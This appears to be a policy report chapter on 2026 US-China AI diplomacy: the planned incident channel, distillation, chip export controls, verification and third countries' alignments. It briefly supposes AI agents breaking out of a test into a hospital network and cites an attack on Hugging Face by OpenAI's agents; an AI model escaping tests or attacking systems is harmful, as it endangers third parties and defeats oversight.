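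Putting AI under the trade mechanism got the talks started quickly because the teams already met regularly. But trade officials don't usually run model evaluations or respond to cyberattacks, and a tariff dispute could now interrupt the discussion of AI safety. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Xi arrived in Washington later that week. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too. Xi sounded more cautious. At the White House, he said the two countries should ensure that AI development "is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

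The leaders did not conclude a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on the day the summit ended. Instead, each government published its own account of what they had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In both accounts, the two main points are that the governments had established a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and that they would create a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

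The White House and Chinese texts differ slightly in wording. The White House text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place "by" November, while the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in" November. Only the White House text says that the leaders agreed to use the term SI. The differences don't change the substance, but the two governments will eventually need a common text if they expect to warn each other about dangerous incidents.

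The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing and managing crises between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders. Most of that working-level structure did not exist yet for AI.

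### What would trigger an incident notice

The September texts describe the channel only as being for "SI incidents" or "AI incidents". Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, describing a direct channel through which each side could alert the other to serious incidents, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he meant prompt warnings about incidents involving the sender's own models. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN similarly reports that the channel is for "major" emergencies.

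On this account, the government of the country where a model was developed would send the notice, and the trigger would be a serious incident. The public statements don't define "serious". They also don't specify:

- which agency sends a notice and which one receives it
- how soon after discovery it must arrive
- what it must contain, and whether the recipient can pass the contents on
- whether sending one is a duty or a courtesy
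- what the recipient should do next

If an American company's AI agents broke out of a test on a Friday night and entered a Chinese hospital's network, the company's engineers would probably notice first. They would have to tell someone in the US government, who would have to judge whether the incident was serious and find the right person in Beijing, who would then have to reach the hospital. A delay at any step could make the warning useless, and none of the published documents assigns responsibility for any of the steps.

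Several American agencies could claim responsibility for the talks. The Treasury leads them, the Commerce Department's AI center tests models, and the National Security Agency decides which systems count as covered frontier models. Responsibilities also overlap in China, where, according to Geopolitechs, the science ministry, planning agency, internet regulator and industry ministry all supported the Chinese side in the Geneva talks. Asia Society considers this kind of bureaucratic overlap a more immediate obstacle than strategic mistrust.

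Open-weight models make it even harder to decide who should send a warning. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack an American bank, the bank and the US government would know first, and the developer may know nothing about it. A rule requiring the developer's country to send the warning would therefore fail for the kind of attack that worries Bessent, who blames Chinese models for attacks carried out with AI.

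The comparison with a nuclear hotline, which appeared in the press in September, is only partly apt. A hotline lets leaders talk during a crisis that both can usually see. An AI incident may be visible to only one company, so the hard part is getting the information to a government. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before the first crisis. Regular test messages would be an easy way to begin, and would also show whether anyone was answering.

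### Shenzhen, and a meeting still unconfirmed

Bessent widened the agenda in his November speech, saying he expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between them. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri proposed a similar next topic in the Chinese outlet Caixin: what developers must do before they release a system. Requiring practices goes much further than exchanging them, but both proposals addressed the stage before release.

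Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He considered the agreement one of the trip's main achievements.

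Human control over military decisions is a broader commitment than human control over major actions. An AI system that chooses a route for a supply truck is making a military decision, but few people would call it a major action. If only major actions count, a swarm of drones might attack individual vehicles without a human approving each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

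The understanding doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account says that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The same article recalls that in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's version is accurate, the new understanding covers far more, but for now it rests on one American official's description.

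Trump's position had shifted since September, when he wanted to leave AI where it was. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and in Shenzhen he had told the other APEC leaders that he opposed any globalist regulation. His support for joint guardrails is compatible with that opposition if he means rules that Washington and Beijing agree on without an international body.

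UDN reported that the second session of the AI Dialogue was due on 27 November, and that teams had been working on the agenda and the list of participants in person and online. As of 5 December, there is no confirmation that the session took place. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is operating.

The military talks have a better record. Defense officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2-3 November, and a working group on maritime safety met in Shanghai on 18-20 November. But the armed forces were still negotiating the memorandum their leaders had endorsed in September. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the US administration. Since even militaries with years of practice at such talks need this long to agree on a memorandum,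 it isn't surprising that the AI channel is unfinished after ten weeks.

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September, twelve days before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model gains some of the stronger one's abilities, and the developer doesn't have to repeat all the research behind them. The developer can do this through one account or thousands, without the original model's weights, and its questions can look much like an ordinary customer's.

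Developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

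The second view seems more plausible, because a company needs capable engineers and a lot of computing power to make good use of the answers it collects. But it doesn't refute the narrower complaint that Chinese companies broke the terms they accepted. The dispute also makes safety talks harder, because each side has to reveal something about how its models behave to exchange testing methods, and American companies that suspect their counterparts of copying will want to reveal as little as possible.

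### Chips and remote access

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. By November 2026 the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy with a license was the H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. Trump suggested that he might allow sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best available, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

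After the Beijing summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell America's most advanced technology to a country that could reverse engineer it and move ahead, Fudan University reported in May. Washington was apparently trying to sell China enough technology to earn money and keep some leverage, but not enough to lose its lead.

A Chinese developer can use chips in Malaysia without importing them by renting computing power from a data center there, sending its data over the internet and downloading the finished model. The Commerce Department moved to restrict this practice on 16 November. Its new rule requires exporters to get a license to ship advanced chips to data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Head Topics lists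 Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as affected destinations, and reports an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Beijing said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. But China didn't mention the chips in its account of the meeting. It said the countries should manage differences they can't yet resolve and prevent escalation. Trump had put off even tougher limits, telling reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

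Enforcing export controls is also a problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

The new restrictions have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. The restrictions have also increased demand for Chinese chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips for its next flagship models.

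Bessent sees few Chinese orders for the H200 and thinks China's own chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Chinese commentators expect the restrictions to speed up self-sufficiency. Both could be right about different periods. A developer that can't get enough chips this year will train fewer models, regardless of what Huawei can supply in 2030.

China restricts technology as well. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using cybersecurity software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms for national security reasons. Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. That proposal resembles the American reasoning for suspending foreign access to Fable 5 in June, since in both cases a government claims the right to withhold a model from foreign users because it could be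 used to attack computer networks.

### Security measures or containment

Chinese officials don't accept that these American measures are about security. On 1 December the commerce ministry said the rules on chips and remote computing power were an attempt to suppress China's AI development, the Hong Kong news site HK01 reported. The ministry was responding to an American notice about the risks of doing business in China. It argued that Washington's unilateral measures were the real source of risk for companies, and called China's new laws defensive and not aimed at any country. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesperson warned against a "technological iron curtain".

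Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, replied for the United States on 1 December. He said the country was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" and wanted strategic stability. He added that Washington would insist on a favorable balance of power in Asia.

Other American officials have given China's argument some support. Rubio justified the chip policy by the need to stay ahead, and Bessent said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead." A purely protective measure wouldn't need that justification, but a government can reasonably believe that its lead protects it. Bessent does, arguing that American laboratories at the frontier provide the best defense against attacks made with Chinese models. Washington also still licenses the H200, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of stopping Chinese AI altogether. "Containment" therefore fairly describes the intent to keep China behind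 in the most advanced chips, but exaggerates the policy as a whole.

The disagreement matters for the AI Dialogue because the Americans have excluded export controls from the talks. From Beijing's point of view, Washington wants to discuss the dangers of advanced AI but refuses to discuss the measure that most affects China's ability to build it. Washington can answer that the two governments would make no progress on incidents if every session turned into an argument about chips.

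### Could either side verify an agreement?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, argues that agreements with China won't work because nobody can verify compliance. This is a serious objection. Arms control treaties can rely on satellites and inspectors to count missiles, which are large and hard to copy, but a model is a set of files that someone can copy in minutes. From outside, a data center training a forbidden model looks much like one running an online shop, so inspectors would need access to chips and software that both countries guard closely.

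How much this matters depends on what a government promises.

| Promise | What the other government would need to check | What it risks if the promise is broken |
|---|---|---|
| To report serious incidents | Little, when a notice arrives, but it can't check silence | Relying on a warning that never comes |
| To share testing methods | Whether a method works, by trying it | Mostly wasted time |
| To act against criminals who misuse AI | Arrests, closed accounts and the number of attacks, all partly visible | Criminals keep a safe haven |
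| To keep humans in major military decisions | Secret command procedures and weapons software | Faster or accidental escalation |
| To limit the training of frontier models | Chips and software at many sites | Falling behind a rival that cheats |

Supporters of talks concentrate on incident notices and misuse by third parties, where they can answer Sacks most easily. If China warns that one of its models is attacking power companies, American engineers can look for the attack themselves. A false warning would waste their time and damage China's credibility, but it wouldn't leave the United States defenseless. Both governments have their own reasons to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, so neither has to rely entirely on the other's goodwill. Bessent originally wanted the dialogue to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, which fits this reasoning.

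Notices still require some trust from the sender, because a government that reports an incident may reveal a weakness in its most advanced model or how its agencies detected the problem. It will be tempted to stay silent about the most embarrassing cases, which may be the ones the other side most needs to hear about. The channel could also do harm if officials took silence as proof that nothing was wrong.

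Sacks is right about limits on training, at least with the inspection methods governments have now, and his objection also applies to the military understanding. But it is a weak argument against the modest steps the two governments have agreed to, because neither has promised any limit on frontier models that would need verification.

### What experts have agreed on unofficially

Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since 2019. This is a Track II dialogue, meaning the participants don't negotiate for their governments, although some are former officials. One result is a glossary of AI terms, in which the experts worked out where their definitions matched and differed.

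The incident channel lacks the kind of groundwork that a glossary provides. Officials could use the same method to agree on what counts as an incident without revealing anything secret about a model. At a Brookings discussion this October, experts again focused on practical steps for the official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

Another unofficial group reached a broader consensus in October 2025 (National Committee on US-China Relations, 2026). Its members agreed that AI poses systemic risks no country can handle alone, and that completely separating the two economies would be "unbearable". They also thought high-level negotiations involving experts could still reduce tensions over tariffs, rare earths and market access.

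People who volunteer for such meetings are more likely than most officials to believe in cooperation, so their agreement doesn't predict what governments will sign. It still weakens the argument that the two countries understand AI too differently to discuss it.

The Tsinghua center has criticized the official process, apparently including China's part in it. A commentary from Tsinghua University criticizes the lack of a clear public agenda, which has left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. It warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments bring their actions closer to their stated aims. It also cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one reason regular contact has become more important. Washington and Beijing have yet to say whether a similar attack would require notification.

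## Countries that deal with both sides

Most governments are not part of the talks between Washington and Beijing, but they still have to decide whose chips to buy, whose models to run and whose organizations to join. In 2026, few countries belong to both the American and the Chinese groups, as would be expected if governments were sorting themselves into two camps. But many belong to neither, which does not fit that pattern.

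### Counting the members

Paraguay became the 26th signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration on 23 October, according to The Hans India's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact*. The signatories are 25 countries and the EU. SESEC lists 37 countries as WAICO members, and Kazakhstan is the only one of them that has also signed the declaration.

| Group | UN members |
|---|---|
| Pax Silica only | 24 |
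| WAICO only | 36 |
| Both | 1 |
| Neither | 132 |
| Total | 193 |

More than two-thirds of the UN's members are therefore in neither group. These figures could be off by one, because by November China counted a 38th WAICO member that SESEC's list doesn't include. They also depend on how one counts the EU, which signed the Declaration alongside six of its 27 member states. If the EU's signature also covers the other 21, then 111 countries are in neither group, which is still more than half.

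The AI Opportunity statement has attracted more governments than either group. It had 35 signatories in June and 54 by 7 October, when Bulgaria's government decided to join, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Many signatories are outside Pax Silica. The Declaration had 24 signatories at the end of June, so at least 11 of the original 35 had signed only the statement. One was Bahrain, whose ambassador signed it, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Another was Lithuania, as Kauno diena's *Lietuva prisijungė prie JAV iniciatyvos stiprinti bendradarbiavimą dirbtinio intelekto srityje* reported. In September, Lithuania was still planning to join the Declaration, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

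Kazakhstan signed the statement too, so at least one country is on all three lists. The State Department published the first 35 names in June, as MLex reported, but the Bulgarian count of 54 comes without names, so any total for the three lists is rough. If every Pax Silica country has signed the statement and Kazakhstan is still the only WAICO member to have done so, the lists cover 54 + 37 − 1 = 90 countries, and 103 of the UN's 193 members are on none of them. Either assumption could be somewhat wrong, but about half of the UN's members would probably still be on no list.

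### What the low overlap shows

If Pax Silica and WAICO had drawn their members at random from the UN's 193 member states, about five countries would be in both (25 × 37 ÷ 193 = 4.8). Only one is, so the small overlap is probably not due to chance, though the reason may not be loyalty to Washington or Beijing.

Pax Silica recruits countries with chipmakers, investors, minerals or ports, while WAICO mainly offers training and help in finding technology. A rich country like Japan doesn't need training places in Shanghai, and a poor one like Lesotho has no chip factories to contribute. Rich countries would probably be more common in Pax Silica and poor ones in WAICO even if the United States and China were on excellent terms.

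This doesn't explain every case. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* points out that Indonesia has large amounts of nickel and silica sand. That would make it an obvious partner for Pax Silica, but it joined only WAICO. Paraguay and the Philippines could presumably use more training in AI, but they joined only Pax Silica. Politics probably played some part in these choices.

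No rule requires governments to choose a side. Neither the Government of Lithuania's full-text copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* nor the Japanese Foreign Ministry's version of the AI Opportunity statement has an exclusivity clause, and WAICO is open to any state. But the Declaration's signatories want to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Washington could later use that phrase against a partner it considers too close to China.

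Washington may already be informally discouraging double membership. According to an analysis on the Armenian site mitk.am, it is telling partners that they can't support "duplicate initiatives". If WAICO is such an initiative, Washington doesn't seem to have acted against Kazakhstan. ITIF counted 25 signatories to the Declaration in August, and Paraguay became the 26th in October, so Kazakhstan had apparently remained a signatory.

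No government is publicly known to have left one group to join the other, and neither group is publicly known to have turned away an applicant because of ties to its rival. Such cases would make the low overlap stronger evidence of two blocs. Both groups are also less than a year old, and many governments may not have decided yet.

### One minister, two ceremonies

On 25 June Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and minister for AI, signed both American texts in Washington. On 16 July he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, where China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put him first among the senior foreigners it named. The same minister signed all three documents, so Kazakhstan's double membership can't be an accident of two ministries following separate policies.

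*Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (Government of Kazakhstan, 2026) explains the country's dealings with the American side. Kazakhstan was the first country in its region to join, and Madiyev wants the country to stop being mainly a supplier of raw materials. He hopes it will process critical minerals at home, make components for batteries and semiconductors, build data centers and train engineers. In return for its minerals, energy and location between Europe and Asia, he expects Kazakhstan to get investment, technology transfer and access to partners' markets.

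Kazpravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* also reports wider access to advanced models, both open and closed. This goes further than the statement, whose signatories say only that they intend to work together to "advance innovation" in such models.

Kazakhstan seems to want a regional role in WAICO, judging by President Tokayev's offer to host a Central Asian office. That role doesn't conflict with anything Madiyev sought in Washington. An American investor could pay for a mineral plant while Kazakh officials take courses from Chinese instructors.

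Conflicts are more likely over particular projects. The Declaration's signatories want "trusted information networks", including fiber-optic cables and data centers. If a Kazakh data center with American chips used Chinese network equipment, Washington might object, and Kazakhstan would then have to replace the equipment or lose the chips. A new plant also can't sell the same ton of processed minerals to both a Chinese battery maker and a Pax Silica partner.

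Kazakhstan also has unusual reasons to join both groups. It borders China and Russia, both WAICO members, and has minerals that the United States wants. Its neighbors Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan joined only WAICO. Kazakhstan's success in signing with both sides doesn't show that other countries could get equally good terms.

### Southeast Asia and AI SPARK

Singapore is a founder of Pax Silica but isn't on SESEC's list of WAICO members, although some accounts call it a second member of both groups. Its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told Parliament on 9 September that Singapore had received an invitation to WAICO and would consider it alongside its other dealings with China. Nothing suggests that Singapore is the 38th member in China's later count.

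Singapore's ministry told Parliament that one-to-one comparisons between initiatives were "less meaningful" than the overall relationship with each partner. Singapore has a Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China. Its minister sits on the ITU's new commission, which has members from both countries. It also started a digital program in the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 UN members that neither power leads. Because it has these channels, Singapore does not need to decide quickly about WAICO.

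The ministry said ASEAN has no common position on either group. Of ASEAN's 11 members, only Singapore and the Philippines have signed the Declaration. Seven have joined WAICO: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam. Thailand and Timor-Leste have done neither.

By membership alone, China is well ahead in the region. But Indonesia appears to have bilateral arrangements with American entities, according to Mondaq, and Bean notes that the second phase of the Pax Pass shipping project is supposed to include Indonesia. The country may therefore get much of what it wants from Washington without signing the Declaration.

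The United States also has a program for the region, AI SPARK, which it launched in July under Pax Silica. According to CNA's *US-China AI race*, it gives financial and technical support to Southeast Asian governments interested in using American AI in the public sector. A tax office, for example, might get help paying for a system that checks returns and training staff to run it. CNA doesn't describe the program as limited to Pax Silica members, so a WAICO member such as Malaysia might also be able to apply.

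AI SPARK addresses a weakness of the American offer, its price. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models for free, while the best American models usually charge for every use. A subsidy can close that gap for a while, but when it ends, the tax office has to pay the full price or rebuild its system around another model. A careful government would therefore ask about the cost in the fifth year as well as the first.

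Other American programs have similar aims. The Atlantic Council describes new financing through the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank, and a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help countries that import American AI use it in public services. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the American approach as a way to "real AI sovereignty", in contrast to global governance. Chinese diplomats also appeal to sovereignty. A country that wants independence from both powers would need some ability to run and modify AI systems itself, whichever supplier it starts with.

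### India, the EU and the Gulf

India joined Pax Silica in February on the sidelines of its AI summit in New Delhi, as Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* reported. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, but Pax Silica leaves China out.

India has not joined WAICO. Indian officials want several trusted suppliers, but nothing they said in June suggested that China would be one. India deals with China on AI governance mainly in forums that also include the United States.

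The EU also deals with both sides. Roberto Viola of the European Commission attended the EU's Pax Silica signing in Washington on 23 June, alongside the German and Greek ambassadors, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). Two weeks later in Geneva, he supported the UN's scientific panel, whose members the United States had voted against. The Commission has not publicly answered China's invitation to join WAICO.

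The EU has a large market and its own AI law, so it can ask for more than most. According to the analysis on mitk.am, Europe should use this leverage to get a multilateral system for reporting frontier AI incidents that works across the divide. Otherwise, it will have to apply whichever of the American and Chinese definitions prevails, or both, according to the analysis. Such a system would be especially useful because the planned US-China channel has no obvious place for a European government whose hospitals or banks are under attack.

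The Gulf states have made different choices. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the Declaration, Bahrain signed only the AI Opportunity statement, and Oman joined WAICO. Saudi Arabia is in neither Pax Silica nor WAICO.

The Emirates have gone furthest to win Washington's trust. According to Middle East AI News, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 has proposed a system that would continuously show where American chips are, who controls them and whether anyone is using them without authorization. Periodic audits, the usual alternative, can miss misuse between visits. G42 is offering to let outsiders see more of its operations in the hope of getting more chips. This strategy suits a country that has decided which supplier matters most, and it would be hard to combine with running sensitive Chinese projects on the same machines.

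### Chinese models on American chips

Governments join organizations, but companies and public agencies buy or download most of the technology, and they often use both American and Chinese products. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told CNA that countries are already running Chinese open-source models on servers with Nvidia chips. He said the two systems can be "mixed and matched" and that many third countries want to do this.

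Countries deal with both sides mainly because of price and access. Chan points out that developing countries want models they can afford to run at scale, and that a company can't switch off a model a customer has downloaded. Tanner and colleagues report the same two motives for the mixing that speakers described at the FCAI dialogue.

A bank in Jakarta that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own Nvidia chips depends on both countries, but neither could easily shut its system down. Washington could block the bank's next order of chips, and Alibaba could stop publishing new versions of Qwen, but the existing system would keep working. If the bank used a hosted American model instead, it could lose access overnight, as foreign users of Fable 5 did in June. The November US chip rule doesn't obviously affect the bank, because the bank isn't renting out its chips to Chinese companies.

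Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, according to mitk.am. This is the best available figure on how widely people use these models, but it doesn't measure their share of the world's AI use.

The download figure doesn't measure how much people use the models, because a developer may download ten and keep none, while a company may serve a million customers from one download. Software can also download the same files repeatedly. The figure doesn't separate American users from Indonesian ones, and it leaves out models that people use through a company's website or paid service, which is how the leading American companies sell theirs. It does show that China is a major supplier of models that people can run themselves.

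The same analysis predicts that export controls could separate the two countries' chips, but that nothing comparable can separate their models, because people all over the world already have copies of the Chinese ones. This seems right for models that are already public, but it's less certain for future ones, since Chinese companies are under commercial pressure to delay their free releases. A customer with last year's Qwen would still have a working model, but it might not be competitive.

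### Two blocs or a better bargain?

People at the FCAI dialogue feared that Pax Silica and WAICO might reinforce a two-bloc view of AI governance. That view could do harm even if few governments join either group. A ministry might reject a good safety test because a Chinese institute wrote it, or avoid a useful training course because attending would look like taking sides. According to the analysis on mitk.am, duplicate infrastructure and incompatible standards would also make AI more expensive for third countries.

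Rivalry also gives those countries bargaining power. The risk of losing partners, which Bean raises, is a good reason for Washington to offer them clear benefits. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) treats the September G20 statement as the start of an American answer to WAICO, but the statement is a weak example because China also endorsed the G20 texts. AI SPARK is a better example of an American answer, since it offers money and engineers and came out in the same month as WAICO, though the United States may have planned it well before the signing in Shanghai.

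A government gets little from this competition unless it has something both powers want. Kazakhstan has minerals, and India and the EU have large markets. Togo has much less to offer. Even useful resources don't guarantee results. Washington welcomed Paraguay for its minerals and hydroelectric power, but the announcement included no projects, investments or construction schedules, according to The Hans India. Chan similarly complains that both groups' practical obligations are still unclear, and he thinks their founders are rushing ahead with too little input from the countries they want to recruit.

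So far the bargaining argument fits the evidence somewhat better, at least for countries with resources or large markets. Most governments have joined neither group, and those that have joined one can still buy from the other side. But this depends on Washington and Beijing continuing to allow it. Chan thinks the main political question is whether either power will press countries to exclude the other's technology in return for access to its own.

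On 15 November, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, the signatories agree to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together and to set up working groups. One of the five proposed groups would deal with the security of AI. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the declaration defines sensitive technologies partly by the advantage that "hostile actors" would gain from acquiring them. The declaration doesn't name China, but a Chinese spokesperson responded the next day by criticizing "exclusive groupings".

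Kazakhstan didn't sign, but neither did most other members of Pax Silica, so this isn't evidence that Washington is punishing it for joining WAICO. According to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), Helberg expected the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign a week later and did not mention Kazakhstan.

Double membership could become harder once the working groups start. If officials discuss weak points in ports, power grids and chip supplies, Washington will have an ordinary security reason to keep out a country that belongs to WAICO with Russia and Iran. Singapore would be a harder case than Kazakhstan, because it signed the San Francisco Declaration about two months after telling Parliament that it was considering China's invitation. If Singapore joins WAICO and keeps its place in the working groups, that will be much stronger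 evidence against a split into two closed blocs than anything Kazakhstan has done.
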